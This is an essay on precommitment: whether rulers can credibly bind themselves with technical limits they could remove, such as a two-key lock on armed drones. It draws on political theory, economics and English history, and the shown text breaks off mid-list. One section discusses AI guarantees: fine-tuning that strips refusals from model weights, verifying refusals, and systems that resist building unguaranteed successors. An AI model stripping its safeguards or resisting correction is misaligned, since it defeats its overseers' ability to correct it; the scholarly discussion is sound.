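# Whether rulers can credibly bind themselves with technical limits they could later remove

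## What it means for rulers to bind themselves

Self-binding, also called precommitment, means acting now to make a later choice harder or impossible. The usual examples are individuals with weak wills, but political theorists have long applied the idea to states. A ruler here is the person or small group, elected or not, that commands a state's armed force. Rulers can try to bind themselves through legal or technical limits. A legal limit is a constitutional clause, statute or directive that forbids the ruler from doing something, and it works only if people enforce it. A technical limit is hardware or software that stops a system from acting unless a set condition is met. Some nuclear weapons have carried locks of this kind since the 1960s. Technical limits matter more as armed forces automate, because automation replaces soldiers, who can refuse orders, with machines such as drones that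 do whatever their software makes them do.

Suppose a president promises never to turn armed drones on domestic opponents, and orders a control system to back up the promise. A drone can release a weapon only after two people each enter a digital key. One is an officer acting for the president, and the other is an independent official outside the chain of command, such as a senior judge. This gives the judge a veto over force, which is the power of someone other than the ruler to stop a weapon or an armed unit from acting. But the president's engineers maintain the system, and they could send out an update in an afternoon that requires only one key. The second key matters only when the judge and the president disagree, and the president can then order the engineers to remove the requirement.

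A ruler may be sincere when she promises to limit her power, but she faces a problem economists call time inconsistency: the plan is best when she makes it, but she will want to drop it later, perhaps in the week after a disputed election. A commitment is credible if others have good reason to expect her to keep it when that time comes, and her sincerity when she announced it is a poor reason. Law (2005) recounts in *The Paradox of Omnipotence* that the English and French kings of the early seventeenth century could unmake any law they made and had a record of repudiating debts when money ran short. Creditors therefore charged them more interest than they charged the kings' wealthy subjects.

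### Ulysses at the mast

The standard example of self-binding comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore any later order to untie him until the ship is clear. When he hears the song he begs for release, but they row on. A "Ulysses contract" now means any arrangement in which someone instructs others in advance to override his later wishes.

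In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses tied to the mast to develop a theory of self-binding. He argued that a person binds himself when he carries out one decision in order to make it more likely that he will carry out another later. A smoker who forgets her cigarettes at home may smoke less that day, but she has not bound herself, because she did not leave them behind in order to smoke less.

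Elster added four conditions. If the earlier act changes the options available later, it must remove at least one existing option. It must set off a causal process in the outside world, which rules out what he called "decisions to decide", such as a private resolution to be firm. It must be easier than resisting the temptation unaided would have been, since otherwise the person gains nothing from it. And it must be an action rather than an omission.

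Technical limits look attractive because they meet the condition about the outside world. The two-key system keeps working however the president feels, whereas her vow to leave the drones on the ground is only a decision to decide. The condition about options is harder for her to meet, because she can still order a strike alone, as she could before the system existed, if she orders the update first.

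Whether a removable limit takes away any of a ruler's options depends on how specifically one describes those options. In Elster's discussion of smoking, someone who goes for a long walk in the mountains without cigarettes cannot smoke. Someone who has told her friends that she is quitting can still smoke, but she can no longer do it without hearing sarcastic comments, and Elster counted losing the option of smoking without them as binding too. He thought that changing one's rewards in this way, together with changing one's desires, usually worked better than physical restriction, which tends to be infeasible or to cost too much.

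On this reading, the drone lock binds the president to the extent that it removes the option to strike alone, tonight, without anyone finding out. The strength of the binding depends on the removal cost, which is everything a ruler must spend, risk or wait for to remove a limit. If two discreet engineers can remove the lock in an afternoon, the removal cost is close to zero and the lock barely binds the president. The mountain walk corresponds to a foreclosure guarantee, a step taken now that makes a later action impossible or nearly so, such as scrapping the drones and the factory that makes them.

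### The crew

The rope that tied Ulysses to the mast was a removable limit. Any of his sailors could have untied it, and he was ordering them to. Pelc opens *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay adapted from a November 2025 lecture, by asking how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

Spinoza argued in the seventeenth century, in a passage Elster (2000) quotes at the start of his chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound*, that the fundamental laws of a state count as the king's permanent decrees. Ministers who refuse an order that conflicts with those laws are therefore obeying the king completely, just as the sailors obeyed Ulysses by leaving him tied up. By this reasoning, an engineer who declines to write the one-key update is serving the president loyally. The argument is good, but it doesn't stop the president from dismissing the engineer.

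By the time he quoted Spinoza, Elster had largely given up the view that a nation uses a constitution to bind itself, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments*, he credits the change to his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He pointed out that Ulysses had also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

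Elster argued that binding a society differs from binding a person. A dieter has a part that plans and a part that craves, and the planning part has some claim to be in charge. A nation has factions, none of which has an inherent claim to speak for the general interest. "Society has neither an ego nor an id," as he put it. When one faction writes a constitution, it mostly restrains its rivals and successors. Elster also doubted that constitutions can bind at all, because a person can hand his will over to something outside himself, but hardly anything lies outside a whole society. He saw international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund as a possible exception, but thought that even they could only increase the penalty for breaking a commitment.

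Both doubts apply to the drone lock. A president who installs it in the last months of her term gives up very little and mainly constrains the next president, who may well come from the other party. A president who imposes the two-key rule on her generals while keeping a private power to waive it binds the generals but not herself. Either system might be worth having, but neither is good evidence that the president has restrained herself.

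### The sovereign who can release himself

An older argument holds that a supreme ruler cannot bind himself even if he wants to. In *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) argues that the sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, makes the laws and so can repeal any law that troubles him whenever he pleases. Hobbes reasons that someone who can be free whenever he pleases is free already. He concludes that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release.

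According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* entry, the legal theorist John Austin similarly held that nobody can command himself except figuratively, and that a legally limited sovereign is therefore as incoherent as a square circle. The same worry arises for private resolutions. Ferrero observes in *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* that untying one's hands mentally takes no more than tying them did.

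Hobbes's argument is valid, I.e. the conclusion follows, but two of its words carry most of the weight.

 

The word "only" leaves room for an outside enforcer, meaning anyone beyond the ruler's command who can punish or block the removal of a limit. A ruler whom such an enforcer can hold to the promise is not bound to himself only. The word "when", in the premise that the sovereign can be free *when* he will, requires repeal to be quick and easy. If the president's update takes two months and the judge learns of it on the first day, the president cannot be free now, only in two months and after a public quarrel.

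Constitutional lawyers know this problem as the question of whether a parliament that can make any law can make one that it cannot repeal. Either answer leaves something the parliament cannot do, and the puzzle has been compared to the old question of whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift. The legal scholar Jeffrey Goldsworthy describes two ways to resolve it. If Parliament's authority is "continuing", every parliament has full power, so none can limit a later one. If it is "self-embracing", Parliament can use its power to reduce that power permanently.

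British doctrine has mostly taken the first view. The Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey, quoted on the Oxford Politics Blog, wrote that parliaments had tried to bind their successors but that the attempt "has always ended in failure". Some judges have since doubted that Parliament's power is unlimited. Ekins, in *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*, cites Lord Hope's statement in the *Jackson* case that Parliament's freedom to legislate is no longer absolute.

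Rulers can also partly bind themselves. In 2005, Law noted that British courts would require Parliament to state unmistakably any intention to leave the European Union, but would honour a statute that did so. Parliament later passed such legislation, and the country left in 2020. Such a requirement allows repeal but keeps a later parliament from repealing by accident or by stealth.

Most written constitutions go further, through entrenchment, which makes a rule harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote. The strictest form is the unamendable clause, which the constitution says nobody may ever change. An escape clause lets the government suspend a limit in stated emergencies. In law, overcommitment is the danger of fixing weak promises with a limit so categorical that it permanently impairs the government. For example, a two-key lock that nobody could ever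 open would still constrain the government after an invader had killed the judge.

Manufacturers face a similar choice when they design a machine. They can build a controller that accepts any update with the right digital signature, which gives whoever holds the signing key something like continuing power over it. Or they can fix the two-key rule permanently in the chip, so that no update can change it. Parliament has no obvious equivalent of the second option. But the rule is permanent only in that chip, and a ruler who controls the manufacturer can order a different one.

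### Whether a people should want this

A further objection applies to rulers who answer to voters, because a limit on the ruler also limits the people who elected her. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how government by consent can be reconciled with a constitution that an earlier convention made hard to change. He answers that some rules create the power they seem to restrict. As Kis summarises the argument in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, a crowd of individuals cannot act as one body until it has settled on a way of deciding, and it will decide nothing if the procedure is open to dispute every time. Holmes compared constitutional rules with the rules of grammar. Consani (2015), in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy*, quotes his conclusion that "collective self-binding can be an instrument of collective self-rule".

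Holmes found support even in the French absolutist Jean Bodin. St. John's *Passions and Constraint*, a review of Holmes's 1995 book of the same name, explains that Bodin defended the king's right to rule by fiat but still advised him to limit himself. He warned that a king who tried to punish heretics and save souls would only provoke rebellion. Bodin recommended restraint because it would make the king stronger, not on moral grounds.

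Jeremy Waldron, the best-known critic of this view, objects chiefly to judges who strike down legislation in the name of a people's earlier commitment to rights. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron 2006) argues that society never committed itself to any particular reading of those rights, so a judge who picks one is not enforcing an earlier commitment. The story of Ulysses tied to the mast fits a precommitment against aberrations such as panic, but not a change of mind among people who reasonably disagree. In earlier work, Waldron also argued that Ulysses's sailors carried out a precise instruction, whereas judges must use their own judgment, and that a delay would deal with passing hysteria well enough.

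Kis replies that these objections would also count against government by legislature, which Waldron accepts, because elected representatives use their own judgment and disagree with many of the people they represent. Kis thinks that sober people can have reason to bind themselves to a procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions. Consani, who criticizes both sides, notes that Waldron seems forced to call it democratic when a majority strips a minority of its rights.

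Waldron's objection applies less to the drone lock than to a bill of rights. "No weapon fires without two keys" is nearly as precise as Ulysses's order "do not untie me", and few people will disagree in good faith about whether the judge has entered a key. The objection is stronger when a president wants to remove the lock. She will say that circumstances have changed and that she has changed her mind for good reasons, and sometimes she will be right. An outsider may be unable to tell whether she is right or, like Ulysses hearing the Sirens, has temporarily lost her judgment. The delay Waldron suggests would help, since panic may pass during the wait and a considered change of mind will survive it, but it would also hold back a ruler who is right and needs to act quickly.

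### Why it matters who owns the machine

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Some follow fairly simple programmed rules, and others rely on AI models. A model's behavior depends largely on its weights, a very large set of numbers, learned in training, that determines what it produces from a given input. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run a copy of the model or train it further. Further training can remove refusals that the developer put in, usually for a small fraction of what the original training cost.

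A government that rents access to a model on a company's servers needs the company's cooperation every day, and the company can withdraw it. The government avoids this dependence if it holds the weights, runs them on its own servers and employs the engineers. Controlling the drones similarly requires the source code, the key that signs updates, the spare parts and authority over the staff. The judge in the example has none of these. She has one of two keys, and the president's engineers decide how many keys the system needs.

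## When removing a limit pays

The judge's key protects people only as long as the president would rather leave the system alone than order the update. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates what that preference depends on.

Let B be the president's gain from removing the limit in a given year. Removal has a direct cost C, which covers the engineers' work, the officials she has to win over and any time the drones spend out of service. There is also a chance q that someone catches and punishes her in time, meaning before she has become too strong to punish. In that case she loses L. Removing the limit is worth B − C − qL to her, and leaving it alone is worth zero, so she keeps it as long as

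B ≤ C + qL

Suppose C is 2, q is 0.5 and L is 10, so the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. In most years B is close to zero, because a president who is winning elections gains little by attacking her opponents. But suppose that each year there is an independent 5% chance that a disputed election, an uprising or a war pushes B above 7. The limit then has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of lasting 20. Because even this limit would probably last ten years, surviving the first decade is weak evidence that a limit is strong.

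If a president can remove the limit secretly, a smaller temptation is enough to make removal worthwhile. If the president's engineers can send the update without anyone noticing, q might fall to 0.1, which would lower the threshold from 7 to 3. If B exceeds 3 in 15% of years, the limit has only about a 4% chance of surviving 20 years. To bring the threshold back to 7, the punishment would have to be five times as severe, 50 instead of 10.

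A delay makes removal less likely without changing the threshold. Suppose the update that removes the limit takes two months, nobody can speed it up, and half of all crises are over by then. Only the other half lead to removal, so the yearly risk falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the limit's chance of lasting 20 years rises to about 60%.

### What the model leaves out

The delay helps much less against a president who starts removing the limit before any crisis than against one whom a crisis takes by surprise. Suppose she expects one crisis in which an unlocked system would be worth 20 to her. If she waits for it, she has an even chance of removing the lock in time, so she can expect 10 before costs. If she starts in a quiet year, she can expect the full 20. A delay may therefore lead a farsighted president to act early. But in a quiet year she has no emergency to point to, and people who notice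 have time to respond. If that raises q to 0.9, the threshold rises to 11.

The formula also assumes that a punished president keeps her gain. If an enforcer blocks the removal, however, she loses the gain too. She then collects B only with probability 1 − q, and she keeps the limit as long as (1 − q)B ≤ C + qL. With the original numbers, this raises the threshold from 7 to 14. With secret removal, the threshold rises only from 3 to about 3.3.

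Two other simplifications make the limit look safer than it is. The model has one president with steady preferences, but over 20 years a country will have several, and some will want unlocked drones more than others. The model also treats q and L as fixed, but they depend on whether people such as legislators, officers and voters decide that punishing her is worth the risk. Fewer of them may think so once she controls armed drones that obey only her.

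### Why good intentions do not solve the problem

In the model, the president need not have lied when she installed the lock. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government that wants only what its citizens want can still break its own best plan. One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. The government can announce that it will never build the dams, but people who understand its incentives build houses anyway, and then the government builds the dams.

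In their two-period model, x₁ is what people do this year and π₂ is the policy the government chooses next year. By next year, x₁ has already happened, so the government picks the best π₂ with x₁ fixed. A plan made in advance should also account for the effect of π₂ on x₁, because people act this year on the policy they expect next year. The two choices agree only if expectations about π₂ do not affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ do not affect the common good.

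Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if the government makes the best choice in each period, given what has already happened and that it will choose the same way later. Such a policy can produce worse results than a fixed rule. In their monetary example, a government that sets inflation this way gets too much inflation and no less unemployment, because people have learned to expect the inflation. They add that policymakers should follow rules even though they are not "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, identifies this as the surprising part of the result, since the problem arises even in a society of identical households, without a greedy despot.

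The drone lock has the same structure. Suppose an armed opposition movement has to decide this year whether to hand in its weapons, and will do so if it expects the judge's key to stay. Once the movement has disarmed, the lock only restricts the president, so she has a reason to remove it. If the movement foresees this, it keeps its weapons, and both sides are worse off than they would have been with a lock she could not remove.

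Kydland and Prescott suggested rules that are slow to change and simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them. For example, Congress might pass tax and monetary rules that take effect only after two years. In the removal model, simplicity raises q, and the two-year wait outlasts most crises. But they made an exception for emergencies. That may be sensible for taxes, but it is a serious gap in a limit on force, because a president is most likely to want the limit gone in an emergency.

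Another common remedy is to hand the decision to someone with different incentives, such as an independent central banker or, in the case of the drones, a judge. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, objects that this does not make policy credible if the government can take the power back at no cost. Giving the judge a key therefore helps only if something else stops the president from taking it back. Jensen also finds that adding a cost of reappointment improves results that already fall short of the best policy, but makes the best policy itself less credible. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, finds that the government will later want to change even the best plan for delegating.

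### Spending money and tying hands

The president might spend a billion dollars on the lock to win people's trust. Whether this should convince anyone depends on which kind of costly signal it is. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds. A leader ties her hands when she arranges to suffer later if she breaks her word, for instance because voters would punish her. She sinks costs when she incurs them in advance, for instance by mobilizing troops. The billion dollars is a sunk cost. It doesn't appear in C + qL, because she has spent it whether or not she later removes the lock, and spending more on a lock doesn't necessarily make it harder to remove.

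Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signaling, which scholars had often confused. A leader who ties her hands changes what she will want to do later, while sinking costs can only reveal something about what she already wants. Real actions often do both. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilization costs money whatever follows and also improves the chance of winning a war, which changes whether fighting is worthwhile.

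Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two signals differ both in when the leader incurs the cost and in whether that cost depends on what she does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds of cost. Quek had mainly threats in mind, but the four kinds also apply to a promise of restraint.

| Kind of cost | When the president pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
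|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | The price of building the two-key system |
| Installment | Later | None | Yearly pay for the judge's technical staff |
| Tied hands | Later | She avoids the cost | Impeachment if she removes the second key |
| Reducible | Now | She gets some or all of it back | A deposit returned if the lock is intact when she leaves office |

Quek then tested all four types of cost in experiments. Each made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs helped when the cost was low. So people give a leader some credit for money she has already spent, even if spending it doesn't change what she will want to do later.

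Fearon concluded that leaders should generally prefer tying their hands when they can. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, replies that they rarely do so in matters of war. Alliance treaties signed since 1945, for example, are all worded flexibly enough to let a member stay out of a war without violating the treaty. Reiter argues that leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war and would rather sink costs, which leaves them free to back out. His argument covers only commitments to fight, not constitutions. But a president may resist a lock on weapons for much the same reason, since it could leave her unable to fight a war, even though it cannot drag her into one.

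### Leaving room for real emergencies

A rigid limit is more likely to be removed if it blocks actions that a decent president would need to take, because it then creates crises in which B is very high. Suppose three in five of the crises that push B above 7 are foreign attacks, and the lock has an exemption for them. The share of dangerous years falls from 5% to 2%, and the lock's chance of surviving 20 years rises from 36% to about 67%. This assumes the president never uses the exemption as a pretext.

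*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies how much freedom to give someone who is better informed than others but biased. Its main example is a person who wants to save but is tempted to spend, and it applies the same mathematics to a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. The real need for spending changes each year, and only the government can observe it. If citizens could check the need, they would write the right amount for each case into the constitution. Since they cannot, a government that wants more money can always report a greater need.

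They found that the best constitution always includes an upper limit on spending. A government that reports the greatest needs would, if left free, spend more than the most citizens would ever want, so citizens lose nothing by capping its spending at that maximum. Under a condition on how often needs of different sizes arise, the best constitution is simply a cap that lets the government spend as it likes up to a fixed amount and never above it.

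The right amount of discretion depends on the size of the government's bias relative to the variation in real need. Suppose the need is either ordinary or twice as great. If the government overvalues spending by half, citizens benefit from letting it spend more when it reports the greater need. If it values spending three times as highly as they do, its reports are of little use, and Amador and colleagues concluded that citizens should allow the same amount in both cases. Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected part of this in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*. They showed that the best contract may include "money-burning", a penalty that harms the decision-maker and benefits nobody, and that it may apply even when the need is greatest.

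For the drones, a cap might let the president alone order them to shoot down incoming missiles, but never to strike on home soil without the judge's approval. A penalty in the spirit of Ambrus and Egorov would let her override the judge on condition that she resigns when the crisis ends. She would use the override if she thought the emergency was worth losing her job over. The penalty works only if she really does have to resign.

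Amador and colleagues assume that the government cannot break the cap. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, instead assume that it can, and that society has only limited penalties. Under certain conditions, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest available penalty for any violation. A limit that the government breaks in extreme circumstances is best only if the penalties are weak and such circumstances are rare. A designer who cannot raise C + qL above 7 faces a similar choice. She can loosen the lock until removing it is never worth more than 7, or keep it strict and accept that it will fail in an occasional crisis. The comparison with budgets makes the strict lock look better than it is, because a deficit limit can apply again the year after a government breaks it, while a president who has removed the lock may never put it back.

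### A state that expects to become much stronger

A limit is hardest to trust when the ruler's power is about to grow. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider an extreme case: how the United States could reassure rival states if it were about to develop AI far more powerful than theirs. Rivals might fear that this AI would give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest are not sure that AI could give any state such an advantage. But a rival that believed it could might start a war to prevent it, so the United States would have reason to show that it would respect other countries' independence.

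One obstacle, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that the promise has to hold after the state that made it has become much stronger. A fine that looks enormous today may look trivial to a far richer country, and other states may no longer be able to collect it. In the removal model, B rises while q and L fall. If B rises to 20 and q falls to 0.1, L has to be at least 180 to keep the limit in place.

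They show in a formal game why a state cannot prove its restraint through sunk costs. The state is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. The rival can attack now, which costs each side c, or wait. If it waits, an aggressive state gains V by dominating it, while a restrained state gains nothing from domination. If c = 10 and V = 50, a restrained state will spend up to 10 on a gesture that prevents the attack. An aggressive state will spend up to 60, because the gesture also lets it dominate the rival later. An aggressive state will therefore copy any gesture that a restrained state is willing to make, and the rival learns nothing from it. Here the lying state gains more from being believed, whereas in the usual theory of threats a determined state gains more than a bluffing one.

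Tying hands can work if the penalty for domination is at least V, which is 50 in this example. Even an aggressive state then holds back, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces. This is the removal condition with the penalty in place of C + qL. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a state's reputation would be a large enough penalty. Voters may not mind if their leaders break a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to benefit, and a dominant state needs other states' goodwill less. Patell and Guest also consider larger material penalties, such as assets held in escrow abroad or automatic damage to the violator's own systems, but regard these as speculative.

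The other obstacle is the type shift problem. A restrained government can lose an election, or its members can change their minds as overwhelming power comes within reach. Suppose the rival would lose 100 if it were dominated and 10 if it attacked. It will wait only if the chance of the restrained state turning aggressive is at most 10/100, or 10%. With a 5% chance each year, the risk exceeds 10% within three years. Patell and Guest present this as a way the tied-hands solution can fail, but a penalty of 50 would also restrain a new government that valued domination at 50. The calculation matters when the penalty is too small, or when the new leaders want domination more than anyone expected.

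Both obstacles look less severe if the rival is uncertain, as it probably would be. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one against it. If it puts the chances of these at 50%, 50% and 30%, and treats them as independent, the combined risk is 7.5%, and it does not attack. Patell and Guest therefore think modest measures could be enough in realistic conditions. The measures might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

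### What a foreclosure guarantee would require

A penalty large enough to deter today may be too small later. A foreclosure guarantee avoids this problem by taking the option away. Patell and Guest describe two versions for AI. Developers could build systems that lack dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design new superweapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or systems that have these capabilities but refuse to use them for domination, even when their operator asks.

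It is hard to keep dangerous capabilities out of an AI system, and hard to make the system reliably refuse to use them. Such capabilities may arise as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to remove them deliberately, and users have repeatedly found ways around refusals. Even a system that never takes part in an attack might help to invent something its owner could use in one, and a ban wide enough to prevent that would also rule out a good deal of useful research.

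The rival would also have to verify two facts:

- The advanced AI systems it knows about cannot, or will not, help to dominate it.
- There are no advanced AI systems that it does not know about.

Checking a known system is difficult because its owner wants to keep the design secret and anyone with the weights can cheaply train the refusals away. A rival that inspects the system in March will know little about its state in June unless the rival can also tell whether someone has changed it. Ruling out unknown systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country to find any secret data center that could train one.

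AI already helps develop new AI, so a system that refuses to help dominate a rival could still help build a successor that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each system might refuse to work on a successor unless the successor carries the same guarantee. They consider this extremely hard to achieve and also dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and this guarantee would deliberately remove some of that ability. The same technique could also make a bad principle permanent.

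### From foreign rivals to a ruler's own citizens

Patell and Guest write about reassuring foreign states, but much of their reasoning also applies at home. A president who plans to use drones against her opponents has more to gain from an impressive lock on them than an honest president does, so the expense of building one should not reassure anyone. Her successor may also want things she does not. The power shift may even be worse at home, because drones can replace the soldiers whose refusal to obey would otherwise have stopped her. Citizens have the most bargaining power before drones replace those soldiers, while she still needs their votes, their taxes and the cooperation of her army.

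In some respects, citizens can hold a ruler to a limit more easily than a foreign rival can. Voters who might forgive a broken promise to an adversary have more reason to punish one that was meant to protect them. Verification may also be easier. A legislature can give its own inspectors security clearances, which no government would readily give to a rival's inspectors, and the engineers who maintain the drones are citizens who might speak out. The inspectors would still have to establish that the known drones have a working lock and that no other drones exist. They would have to repeat this for each new generation of drones, which might be built without the lock.

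Patell and Guest also have a different aim. They want to prevent a war, so a measure can succeed just by making a rival less suspicious. Citizens need the lock to hold when the president wants to remove it. If they trust a weak lock and stop watching her, q falls, and they may be less safe than they were without it.

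## Who punishes a ruler who removes a limit

In the removal model's first example, 2 of the 7 units protecting the judge's key are the direct cost of removal, C, and the other 5 are the expected punishment, qL. Engineers can raise C by building a better lock, but the penalty L depends on other people.

Most theorists of constitutions take a similar view of written rules. Police who answer to the president can't be relied on to enforce a limit on her. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, complain that much of the research on law assumes a government able to enforce it, and so leaves unexplained how anyone establishes legal order where none exists. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that a constitution has to be self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have reasons to keep the bargain after making it. Theorists disagree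 about who supplies those reasons.

### England after 1688

In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. After a year he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They didn't get their money back until 1628. Lenders can punish such a king by refusing to lend to him again, but North and Weingast point out that a king fighting for survival cares little about future credit. Other rulers broke their word once they could borrow elsewhere. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews after Italian merchants began operating there on a larger scale.

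In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary. From then on, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan. Parliament represented many of the people with money to lend, so those who would lose from a default could veto it. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. From 1694 the new Bank of England managed the government's loans. It would have had to stop payments if the king stopped paying what he owed it, so a default would have cut off his current borrowing. The king would also have remembered that opponents had removed both Charles I and James II from the throne within forty years of each other.

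Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 (2–3% of national output) to nearly £17 million in 1697 (roughly 40%). The government paid 14% interest on its first large long-term loan in 1693, between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and 3% in the 1730s. Such a sudden increase in borrowing would normally raise interest rates, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer risk.

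Later research has weakened that inference. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. In North and Weingast's own figures, the 3% loans came more than forty years after 1688. Other historians argue that the important changes in taxation had developed gradually since the Civil War.

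In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) defends the revolution's importance on narrower grounds. He thinks the Stuart kings' main problem was that nobody trusted them to respect Parliament's rights, and that Parliament solved it by granting money for short periods. It gave William the customs revenue for two terms of six months, then for terms of one, four and five years. Cox calculated the share of each king's income that Parliament could threaten to end, giving less weight to money it could stop only later. The share was about 7% for James II and 69% for William. Once Parliament had this hold over the king, it voted him much more money, and by 1700 tax receipts were three times their average between 1665 and 1685.

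Cox's measure, the share of the king's income that Parliament could end, is more useful here than the interest rates. It comes closer to measuring L because it shows what the king stood to lose by quarrelling with Parliament. Lenders also charge for the risk that a country will lose a war, so a high interest rate doesn't prove that its king was unbound.

Law describes the settlement as moving the problem from the Crown to Parliament. North and Weingast explain why Parliament didn't behave like the old kings. Only the Crown could propose spending, only Parliament could grant it, and the king could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him. Abuse was harder to arrange because it needed the cooperation of the Crown, Parliament and the judges.

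Money gives a legislature a weaker hold over armed force. North and Weingast remark that the Crown would have controlled a standing army, and that if England had had one, it might have developed more like France or Spain. James II had an army by 1688, but several of its senior officers, including John Churchill, deserted him when William landed. Parliament then made it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without its consent. In Cox's account, a king who wanted to crush Parliament would then have to break the law early, which would give his opponents time to organize. Refusing to fund drones next year would give a modern legislature little protection against a president who needs them for only one night.

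### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Parliament could meet, debate and vote on what to do about a king, but citizens have no such meeting place, and each takes a risk by resisting alone. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the policing of rulers as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, starts with the simplest case, one sovereign and two citizens.

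Here is an example with made-up numbers, using the drone lock. Suppose the president has removed the judge's key and two groups, A and B, must each decide whether to resist. If both resist, she loses power and the new government restores the lock. If only one does, she stays in power. Living under unlocked drones lowers each group's result by 3, and resisting lowers a group's own result by 1 whatever else happens. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's.

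| | B resists | B stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | −1, −1 | −4, −3 |
| A stays quiet | −3, −4 | −3, −3 |

Both groups do best if both resist. But if A expects B to stay quiet, A should stay quiet too, since resisting alone would raise its loss from 3 to 4. The same holds for B, so the president can survive even though everyone would like to be rid of her. With these numbers, A should resist if it thinks B has at least a one-in-three chance of resisting.

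A clear rule can make it more likely that different groups will act together to punish a violation. If the constitution says that no drone may fire without the judge's key, and everyone knows that everyone else has read it, each group can predict how the others will see a strike that the judge refused to approve. In *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution*, Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast (2015) call such a rule a focal point, something that leads people to expect the same response from one another. They also argue that a constitution lasts longer if it lowers the stakes of politics, so that losing an election is less frightening. Hadfield and Weingast add that ordinary people can do much of the punishing by refusing to cooperate with a violator, provided they share a standard for what deserves punishment.

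The president can try to blur what counts as a breach. She might leave both keys in place but give the second one to an "independent commissioner" whom she appoints. If group A calls this a breach but group B calls it an administrative change, A can no longer count on B. A software update poses a different problem because there may be no public event to respond to. If only A's engineers have found the new code, they first have to convince B that it exists.

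The president can also divide the groups by threatening only one of them. Suppose she promises to use the drones only against A, and offers B favours worth 1 for staying quiet. B would then end up at −1 if it joined a successful resistance and +1 if it stayed quiet, so it would lose 2 by helping A. B might still help, to keep A as an ally in case the president targets B next and makes it lose 3, but only if it thought the chance of that was above two in three. Bandeira (2024) raises a related worry that constitutions in general rely on self-interested enforcers whom a leader can bribe or threaten.

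### A leader whose supporters can depose him

The president also depends on the people who put her in power and keep her there. Myerson (2008) calls such supporters captains and, in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, asks how a leader can recruit them. Captains fight for a leader because he promises to pay them after he wins, but once his rivals are gone, he can enjoy power without them for a while. If nothing stops him from cheating them, they have no reason to fight.

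In Myerson's main example, the country yields 90 a year and a new challenger appears every five years on average. Fighting in a battle costs each captain 5. If the leader and his rivals each have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, and a captain will fight only if the leader promises him at least 2.5 a year for as long as he rules. Paying 30 captains takes 75 of the 90 each year, which leaves the leader 15.

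Keeping his promises is worth 100 to the leader, after allowing for the risk of losing future battles and a discount rate of 5%. If he pays nobody, he keeps all 90 a year until the next challenger arrives and overthrows him. That is worth 360, so he will cheat.

What the captains can do about it depends on how they are organized:

- Under an absolute leader, each captain deals with him separately. A captain whom he cheats leaves, but the others don't find out. In the example, such a leader can recruit nobody once his rivals have more than about 12 captains.
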